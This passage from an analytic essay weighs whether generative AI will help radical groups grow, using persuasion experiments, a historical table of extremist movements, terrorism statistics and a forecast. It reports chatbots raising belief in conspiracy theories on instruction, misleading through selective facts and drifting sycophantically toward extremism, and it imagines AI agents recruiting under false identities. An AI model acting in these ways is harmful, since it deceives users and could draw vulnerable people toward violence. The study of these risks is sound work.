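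The average participant went from 55 points to about 69, from doubt to leaning towards belief. It is misleading to compare the rise of 1.19 standard deviations here with the 0.08 in the earlier experiments with extremist material described above. Costello and colleagues selected people who were already near the middle of the scale, so answers varied little before the conversation and even a modest change in points is large in standard deviations. Seven percent of those who heard arguments for the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 16 percent of those who heard arguments against it.

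The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. Afterwards the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Because everyone received the correction immediately, the researchers could not measure how long the beliefs would otherwise have lasted. People misled by an extremist would not normally receive such a correction.

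Companies can limit this kind of persuasion. In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When promoting the theories, it then raised belief by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against them. Its ability to reduce belief hardly changed. The model could still mislead people by choosing true facts selectively. In a fourth experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all promoted the theories when instructed to, raising belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief among its users fell by 14 points.

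People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views made no clear difference. This is somewhat reassuring about the hundreds of millions of regular users, though the study could not show whether using AI had made people more resistant or resistant people use AI more.

The fourth experiment also came closest to measuring behaviour. Before and after the conversation, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it, and rose by between 4 and 9 points after Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it. None of the three increases was statistically significant by the usual standard. Many participants had become more willing to believe the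 theory but not much more willing to say so in public, and posting about a conspiracy theory takes far less commitment than joining a radical group.

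## What the past record predicts about generative AI

Chatbot experiments last minutes or weeks, too short to show how fringe movements grow over years. Older media have been around long enough to supply a base rate, if the past cases resemble generative AI closely enough. Each of the 19 groups below used a medium while it was fairly new or had a sympathetic film or broadcaster, except the Nazi Party, whose opponents controlled German radio until 1933. The list omits Kramer, who wrote a witch-hunting manual, because he persuaded magistrates and never led a movement. "Unknown" means that nobody has estimated how the group would have done without the medium.

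| Group | Size at the start | Alarm | Measured effect | Control of the medium | Offline organisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luther's reformers, 1517 | A professor, soon with a prince behind him | Split in the Church | Cities with a press 11 to 29 points likelier to be Protestant by 1600 | Competing printers | Students, councils, princes | Mass movement |
| Anabaptists, 1525 | One circle in Zürich | Death penalty across the Empire | Unknown | Competing printers | Travelling preachers, few protectors | Under 1% of the population; held one city briefly |
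| Ranters, about 1650 | A handful of writers | Blasphemy and orgies | Unknown | London booksellers | Almost none | Gone within years |
| Quakers, 1652 | A few preachers | Armed rising | Unknown | London booksellers | Preachers, meetings, common fund | About 1% of England |
| Anarchists outside Spain, 1880s | Several thousand | Murder of every monarch | Unknown | Own papers; hostile dailies | Clubs and workplaces | Small minority; scattered murders |
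| Spanish anarchists, 1890s | Remnant of a collapsed movement | Bombings | Unknown | Own local papers | Union from 1910 | Hundreds of thousands in the union |
| Second Klan, 1915 | One group near Atlanta | Worse race relations | About 1 million extra members | Film company | Paid recruiters, local chapters | 4 million by 1924; 30,000 by 1930 |
| Nazis, 1928 to January 1933 | 2.6% of the vote | Radio's power over listeners | Lost about 4 points in 1930 | Hostile state | Branches, rallies, marches | 37% of the vote, then office |
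| Coughlin's allies, 1936–40 | New party; small pro-Nazi group | Propaganda tricks | Bund branches 9 points likelier; no clear gain for the party | Station owners | Weak | Under 2% of the vote; 25,000 in the Bund |
| Khomeini's circle, 1977 | At most 75 loyal clerics | Almost none | Unknown | Anyone with two recorders | Mosques and bazaars | Took power |
| Egypt's armed Islamists, 1970s–90s | Small cells | Militant sermons | Unknown | Anyone with two recorders | Cells; state controlled leading religious institutions | Insurgency, no mass following |
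| Rwanda's Hutu extremists, 1993 | Faction of the ruling elite | Little abroad | About 10% of perpetrators | The faction's backers | Army, militias, officials | Took power; genocide |
| American white supremacists online, 1984–2010 | A few thousand | Revival of the Klan | 21% more hate crime per added broadband provider; no extra groups | Own boards and sites | Shrinking groups | Fewer members, some lone killers |
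| Al-Qaeda online, 2001–11 | Network driven from its bases | Sleeper cells | Unknown | Own forums, some infiltrated | Lost its camps | Fewer cross-border deaths |
| Islamic State's recruiting abroad, 2012–19 | Armed group in Iraq | "Devil on the shoulder" | Unknown | Platforms | Army, friends, street preachers | Up to 41,490 foreigners; lost its territory |
| Racist attackers on social media, 2007–17 | Scattered, uncounted | Faster spread of white supremacy | More hate crime, mostly where hostility was high | Platforms | Little | More attacks, no mass movement |
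| Alt-right, 2015–18 | Small new groups | "Rabbit hole" | Unknown | Platforms and web hosts | Thin | 500 to 1,000 at its largest rally, then decline |
| QAnon, 2017 | One anonymous poster | Recommendations to ordinary users | Unknown | Platforms | None | 15% agreed with its core claim; no organisation |
| 764, 2021 | One teenager | FBI priority | Unknown | Platforms | None | Hundreds of people under investigation |

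### Six in seven or one in sixteen

Researchers have estimated the medium's effect for seven of the 19 groups. It helped six of them and hurt the Nazis. For the American white supremacists and the racist attackers on social media, the effect was more hate crimes, and nobody has shown that the medium brought an organisation new members.

Far fewer groups became mass movements. If that means winning hundreds of thousands of participants or taking over a national government, six of the 19 did: Luther's reformers, the Spanish anarchists, the Klan, the Nazis, Khomeini's circle and Rwanda's Hutu extremists. This count is generous, since many members of the Spanish anarchists' union mainly wanted higher wages. Islamic State is a borderline case because it ruled parts of two countries for several years but took them with an army rather than through Twitter.

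A movement can also succeed without help from a new medium. The Nazis grew while their opponents controlled radio, and nobody knows how much newspapers helped the Spanish anarchists or cassettes helped Khomeini. Only three of the 19 cases, the Protestant reformers, the Klan and the Rwandan extremists, became mass movements with measurable help from a new medium.

Some of these probably do not belong in a list of small radical groups. Luther had a prince's protection, Khomeini was famous, and the Rwandan extremists who used the station RTLM came from the ruling elite. Leaving them out changes the rates as follows.

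| Groups counted | Medium helped, of groups studied | Became a mass movement | Became one with measurable help |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 6 of 7 (86%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 19 (16%) |
| Without Luther | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Without Khomeini | 6 of 7 (86%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Without RTLM | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Without all three | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 16 (19%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |

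The rate of measurable help hardly changes. But the Klan becomes the only small group that grew into a mass movement with measurable help, and it also had paid recruiters. One case in 16 is a weak basis for a forecast. Even if the 16 groups were a random sample of all the groups that used these media, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from 0.2 to 30 percent.

Many groups will use generative AI, so it may be better to forecast by counting media rather than groups. The record covers seven: printing, the cheap press, film, radio, cassettes, websites and social media. Only film measurably helped turn a small group into a mass movement, which gives a rate of one in seven.

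### Forgotten groups and remembered alarms

The 16 groups are not a random sample, because historians write mostly about groups that did something memorable. They have not written about most of the preachers who recorded sermons in the 1970s and won nobody over. The Southern Poverty Law Center listed a few hundred hate sites at the end of the 1990s, and nearly all of them are now forgotten. If each had its own row in the table, the share of small groups that became mass movements with the medium's help would fall from one in 16 to less than one in 100.

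The six-in-seven figure is probably too high as well, because economists tend to look for an effect where they expect one, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find one.

Other biases make new media look safer than they were. People remember loud alarms that came to nothing, such as the Martian panic and the stories of Ranter orgies. A list of famous alarms would leave out Iran, where the CIA saw no revolution coming, and Rwanda, where the Pentagon advised against jamming the station. Governments also crushed some movements early. The Anabaptists might have become far more numerous if rulers had not executed them, so their small numbers are weak evidence of what print could have done for a sect that the authorities left alone. 764 is only five years old, and the second Klan had barely started to grow at that age.

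### Technology panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben proposes a four-stage cycle to explain why these alarms recur. People begin to worry about a technology, often because they link it to a social change that already troubles them. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they treat each technology as unlike the last. Before they produce much that could guide policy, a newer technology becomes popular and people worry about that instead.

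One of her examples is Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and reported in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to radio plays.

Orben writes about children's well-being, not extremism, and her cycle explains why people worry about a new technology, not whether they are right to worry. Radio dramas did not ruin a generation of children, but radio did help recruit killers in Rwanda. Her point that scientists start again with each new technology fits terrorism research rather well. The argument over whether a chatbot can replace a human recruiter repeats much of the 2008 argument over whether online forums had replaced face-to-face radicalization.

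Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, describe two false alarms about terrorists adopting new weapons. After 2001 Western leaders feared that al-Qaeda would acquire weapons of mass destruction, and in 2009 President Barack Obama warned that terrorists might attack the United States with "a few key strokes on the computer". Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. But the researchers also credit colleagues who paid early attention to livestreaming on social media, which attackers did take up. They note that terrorists have adopted new means of communication quickly and new weapons slowly. Chatbots are a means of communication, so this history is less reassuring about their use in recruitment than about their use in making bombs.

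### Attacks and deaths since 1970

The number of terrorist attacks in Western Europe fell as new media spread. If new media had greatly increased political violence in rich countries, it would probably have risen. Quartz's *Charted* counts more than 16,000 attacks in Western Europe in the 45 years to 2015 and describes them as much more common before 1995 than after. Our World in Data's *Terrorism in Western Europe* puts deaths between 2000 and 2017 at just under 1,000, about as many as in two or three years of the 1970s. The Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA caused much of the earlier violence, and both had members, weapons and local support.

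Both sources use the Global Terrorism Database, whose series on Our World in Data ends in 2021. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) covers later years but uses a different database, which starts in 2007. In its figures for the West, which include Australia, deaths peaked at 194 in 2016 and attacks at 176 in 2017. In 2025 there were 53 attacks and 57 deaths. Deaths were nearly four times the 2024 number, but two attacks, in New Orleans and at Bondi Beach in Sydney, accounted for 29 of the 57. The United States had 28 deaths, and Canada had no attacks for the first time in the series. In Western and Central Europe, deaths fell from 25 to 14 and attacks from 81 to 51, according to Defence24's *Terrorism in Western and Central Europe*. The two regional groupings do not match, so the figures cannot be added.

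Attacks in the West have risen since chatbots became popular in late 2022. The institute counted 32 in 2023, 52 in 2024 and 53 in 2025. Chatbots may not be the reason, since the war in Gaza began in October 2023 and antisemitic violence increased sharply afterwards. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of radicalization, because police stop many plots. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counted 58 attacks in the EU in 2024 and 45 in 2025, including attacks that failed or that police foiled. Only 22 of the 45 went ahead. Arrests for terrorism rose from 426 in 2023 to 449 in 2024 and 486 in 2025. There may have been more extremists, or the police may have become better at finding them. Europol warns against judging the threat from such counts alone.

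The problem is worst for the young, who are also heavy users of chatbots. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that Western security services foiled 97 percent of plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68 percent of plots by adults alone. At that rate, if plots involving minors doubled from 100 to 200, completed attacks would rise only from three to six. Minors' share of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America tripled between 2021 and 2025, to 42 percent, though that share depends on which cases police choose to open.

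Terrorism counts also miss some violence because of how they define terrorism. The Global Terrorism Database leaves out most American school shootings because they are not political, and it might leave out an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge for the same reason. Europol notes that some violence by networks such as 764 does not meet national definitions of terrorism. An attacker who belonged to no movement and whose motives came from a private conversation with a chatbot could easily go uncounted.

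Some analysts look at speed instead of numbers. Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026), in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, warn that AI could further shorten the time between radicalization and action. The Institute for Economics & Peace estimates that radicalization took 18 months on average in 2005, 13 months in 2016 and can now take weeks. But *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but western fatalities surge*, a page on the institute's Vision of Humanity website, gives 16 months for 2002, which would mean that radicalization slowed before it sped up. Glazzard and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure this well, because researchers have to decide for themselves when a person's radicalization began and ended.

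### Fifty more people

Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, compares chatbots with the film *Taxi Driver*. Huge numbers of people have seen the film, and one of them, John Hinckley, shot President Ronald Reagan in 1981 to impress one of its actresses. Allen thinks a chatbot is far more likely than a film to push someone towards violence, because it replies to the user and often agrees, but expects such cases to remain exceedingly rare.

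Because extremist violence is so rare, a change in its rate can be important and still escape notice. Suppose that in a country of 50 million adults, 500 people, or one in 100,000, become involved in extremist violence each year. If chatbots raised that rate by 10 percent, 50 more people would become involved, and the average adult's risk would rise by one in a million. But if one in ten of those 50 people carried out an attack, there would be five more attacks that year.

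Researchers would struggle to detect a rise from 500 to 550 people a year. Even if they could randomly assign people to use chatbots or not, they would need about 165 million people in each group, more than three times the adult population, for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. National statistics might work only slightly better. The yearly count of rare, independent events usually varies by about its square root, so a count that averages 500 would usually vary by about 22. A jump to 550 would stand out if the police identified everyone. If they identified only one person in ten, the count would rise from 50 to 55, well within the usual variation of about seven.

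A doubling would be much easier to see, even with poor detection, because the count would go from 50 to 100. The actual number of attacks in the West rose by about two-thirds between 2023 and 2025, which is more than chance would usually produce. But the total cannot show how much of that rise, if any, came from chatbots. A 10 percent increase from chatbots on the 32 attacks of 2023 would be about three attacks, too few to separate from the effects of the war in Gaza or ordinary variation.

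### Updating the base rate

New evidence should change a base rate. The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)**

The rate of one medium in seven gives odds of 1 to 6 for the claim that generative AI will measurably help some small group become a mass movement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that police discover a group that has enlisted 1,000 people through automated conversations. If that discovery is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 6, a probability of 33 percent.

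Another experiment in which a chatbot shifts political opinions by ten points should change the probability much less. Several experiments have already found such shifts, and more would be likely whether or not a mass movement followed. If the new result is only 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises from 14 to 17 percent. If several more years pass without any organised recruitment by chatbot, and that outcome is 0.7 times as likely when the claim is true, the probability falls from 14 to 10 percent.

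Forecasters can multiply several likelihood ratios together only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Thirty cases of attackers asking chatbots for help with planning do not provide thirty separate reasons to expect a mass movement, because such cases would be about as common if that expectation were wrong.

### A medium that can recruit

The base rate will be a poor guide if generative AI differs from older media in a way that matters to radical groups, and one serious possibility is that it can do the work of a recruiter. Millions of Americans watched *The Birth of a Nation*, but almost nobody joined the Klan until paid recruiters went from town to town. Every earlier medium increased reach without supplying recruiters, whereas a chatbot can deliver the message, answer questions, remember what a person said last week and ask them to join.

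*When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026) describes Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian in Syria who became one of Islamic State's most influential recruiters in Southeast Asia in 2015 and 2016. He won followers' trust through informal, personal contact on Facebook and Telegram, which one person can keep up with only a limited number of people. Yeo fears that extremists will hand this work to AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out long tasks with digital tools and little supervision. An agent could look for people who seem vulnerable, approach them under an invented identity and keep up a separate conversation with each.

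Yeo concedes that there is no evidence yet of organized recruitment by chatbot, and that AI agents may not change how people become radicalized. Extremist groups have shown some signs of interest. In a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Subrahmanian and Daniel Byman cite a report that a group affiliated with al-Qaeda had offered a guide to using chatbots to radicalize recruits. Europol says that extremists in the EU used bots and chatbots to boost recruitment in 2025, but it describes no cases and gives no numbers.

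An agent also needs accounts to contact strangers, and platforms can suspend those accounts, as Twitter did with those of Islamic State's supporters. If agents make it easy to start conversations, advertisers, fraudsters and political parties will start them too, and people will probably learn to ignore messages from strangers. Yeo wants governments to forbid agents from contacting people first.

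These obstacles may not be enough. The network 764 has done great harm with no offline organisation, limited mainly by the hours its members can spend in conversation. AI agents could remove that limit. The older record offers little evidence about this possibility, because no earlier medium could do a recruiter's work.

### Agreement and privacy

Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that an ordinary chatbot can radicalize someone even if no extremist is involved. He expects users to become attached to a chatbot that agrees with them, accept slightly more extreme statements in each conversation, and then believe they reached their conclusions alone. Friends and relatives usually object when someone starts to talk about violence, but a chatbot may not. Varga's company has built a system that monitors conversations with AI for signs of radicalization, so he stands to gain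 if governments share his concern.

Some of Varga's argument has support. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of ten chatbots, replies became riskier as conversations went on. But Varga acknowledges that in several of his cases the attacker used the chatbot mainly to plan. His claim that people will cling to beliefs they think are their own is also doubtful, because a correction quickly undid the conspiracy beliefs in Costello and colleagues' experiments. Those participants had talked to the chatbot only briefly, though, and the effects of months of conversation with a trusted companion might be harder to undo.

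Varga also argues that conversations with chatbots are invisible to counterterrorism officials, but the company that runs the chatbot can usually see them. No printer could find out what a reader thought of a pamphlet, and nobody kept a record of what Iranians said to each other after hearing a sermon on tape. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had the information, and the problem was what it did with it. According to lawsuits against the company, staff recommended telling the police, and the attacker opened a second account after the company closed the first. OpenAI says it would now refer such an account to the police.

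### Demand and organisation

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. False stories were abundant and free long before generative AI, yet the average internet user saw few of them, and a small group of committed partisans consumed most. Producers could already make falsehoods cheaply, but getting people to look at them took money and effort. In a follow-up, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) found that the large effects many people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen.

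This argument works well for the average voter but less well for extremists, because a radical group does not need many people, and the few who already want its material are the most likely to join. Simon and colleagues also said in a footnote that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but they set this aside as entirely speculative. That was reasonable in 2023. Since then, experiments have shown that chatbots can persuade people, and agents have become able to carry out long tasks, so the argument no longer covers the most worrying possibility.

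In the CSIS brief, Subrahmanian and Byman expect the effects of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Most terrorist groups are short of money and skilled people and prefer methods they know will work. Most propaganda fails. AI also cannot supply the trust, experience and coordination that a complex attack requires. Glazzard and colleagues add that jihadists may distrust religious text written by AI, because they value recognised scholars and texts.

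The history since 1517 supports their claims about organisation. Nearly all the groups that became mass movements had congregations, party branches, a union or paid recruiters. A lone attacker needs none of these, so the argument is less reassuring about violence than about radical groups gaining power.

### Who controls the conversation

Whoever controls a medium can limit what radical groups gain from it. Station owners took Coughlin off the air, and Twitter's suspensions cost Islamic State much of its public audience. AI companies have even more control over a chatbot, since they can read conversations, change how the model replies and close accounts.

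But reading conversations does not make dangerous users easy to find. Suppose the 50 million adults in the invented country all use one chatbot, and the company's software flags 90 percent of the 500 who are turning to violence. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will produce about half a million false alarms for 450 correct ones. Fewer than one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous. The company could have its chatbot respond more carefully to all of them, but the police could not investigate them all. Subrahmanian and Byman warn that counterterrorism agencies using AI will face similar errors and may trust its judgements too much.

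Companies also have no control over a model that someone runs on a private computer. The website Hugging Face offered 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026, according to Subrahmanian, and many developers of such models have little reason to include safeguards. In this respect a downloaded model resembles a cassette more than a radio station. Someone who runs an extremist chatbot still has to persuade strangers to talk to it, and the people who seek it out mostly agree with it already, as subscribers to radical newsletters did.

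Governments, companies and charities can use the same technology to argue people out of extreme beliefs, as chatbots have done with conspiracy theories in experiments. Nobody knows whether the people most at risk would keep talking to a chatbot that disagreed with them, and some would probably switch to one that did not.

### A conditional forecast

If most people keep using chatbots that their makers monitor, and platforms keep removing most automated accounts, the most likely result is a modest increase in violence by people with few ties to any group, mainly in places where hostility is already high. There is perhaps a two in three chance that researchers will eventually measure such an increase somewhere. That is a little below the rate of four in five among the small groups, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Past estimates suggest a rise of between a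 tenth and a third in the places most affected.

Under the same conditions, generative AI has perhaps a one in ten chance of measurably helping a small group become a mass movement by the early 2040s. That is below the rate of one medium in seven because companies have more control over chatbots than printers or film-makers had over their audiences, and because no organised recruitment by chatbot has come to light so far. These numbers are judgements, and a reasonable person could halve or double them.

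If agents can approach strangers freely and people answer them, the chance should be higher, perhaps one in five. Groups with local branches that can welcome the people the agents find would be best placed to benefit. Small online networks like 764 could also do much more harm without becoming mass movements.

AI would be most likely to greatly increase radicalization if a radical group already held power. The largest measured effect of any medium on recruitment came from German radio after January 1933, when the Nazis controlled it and broadcasts accounted for more than half of the party's new members. A government that controlled its citizens' chatbots would have the same advantage, and it would also have a record of what each citizen had said to them.
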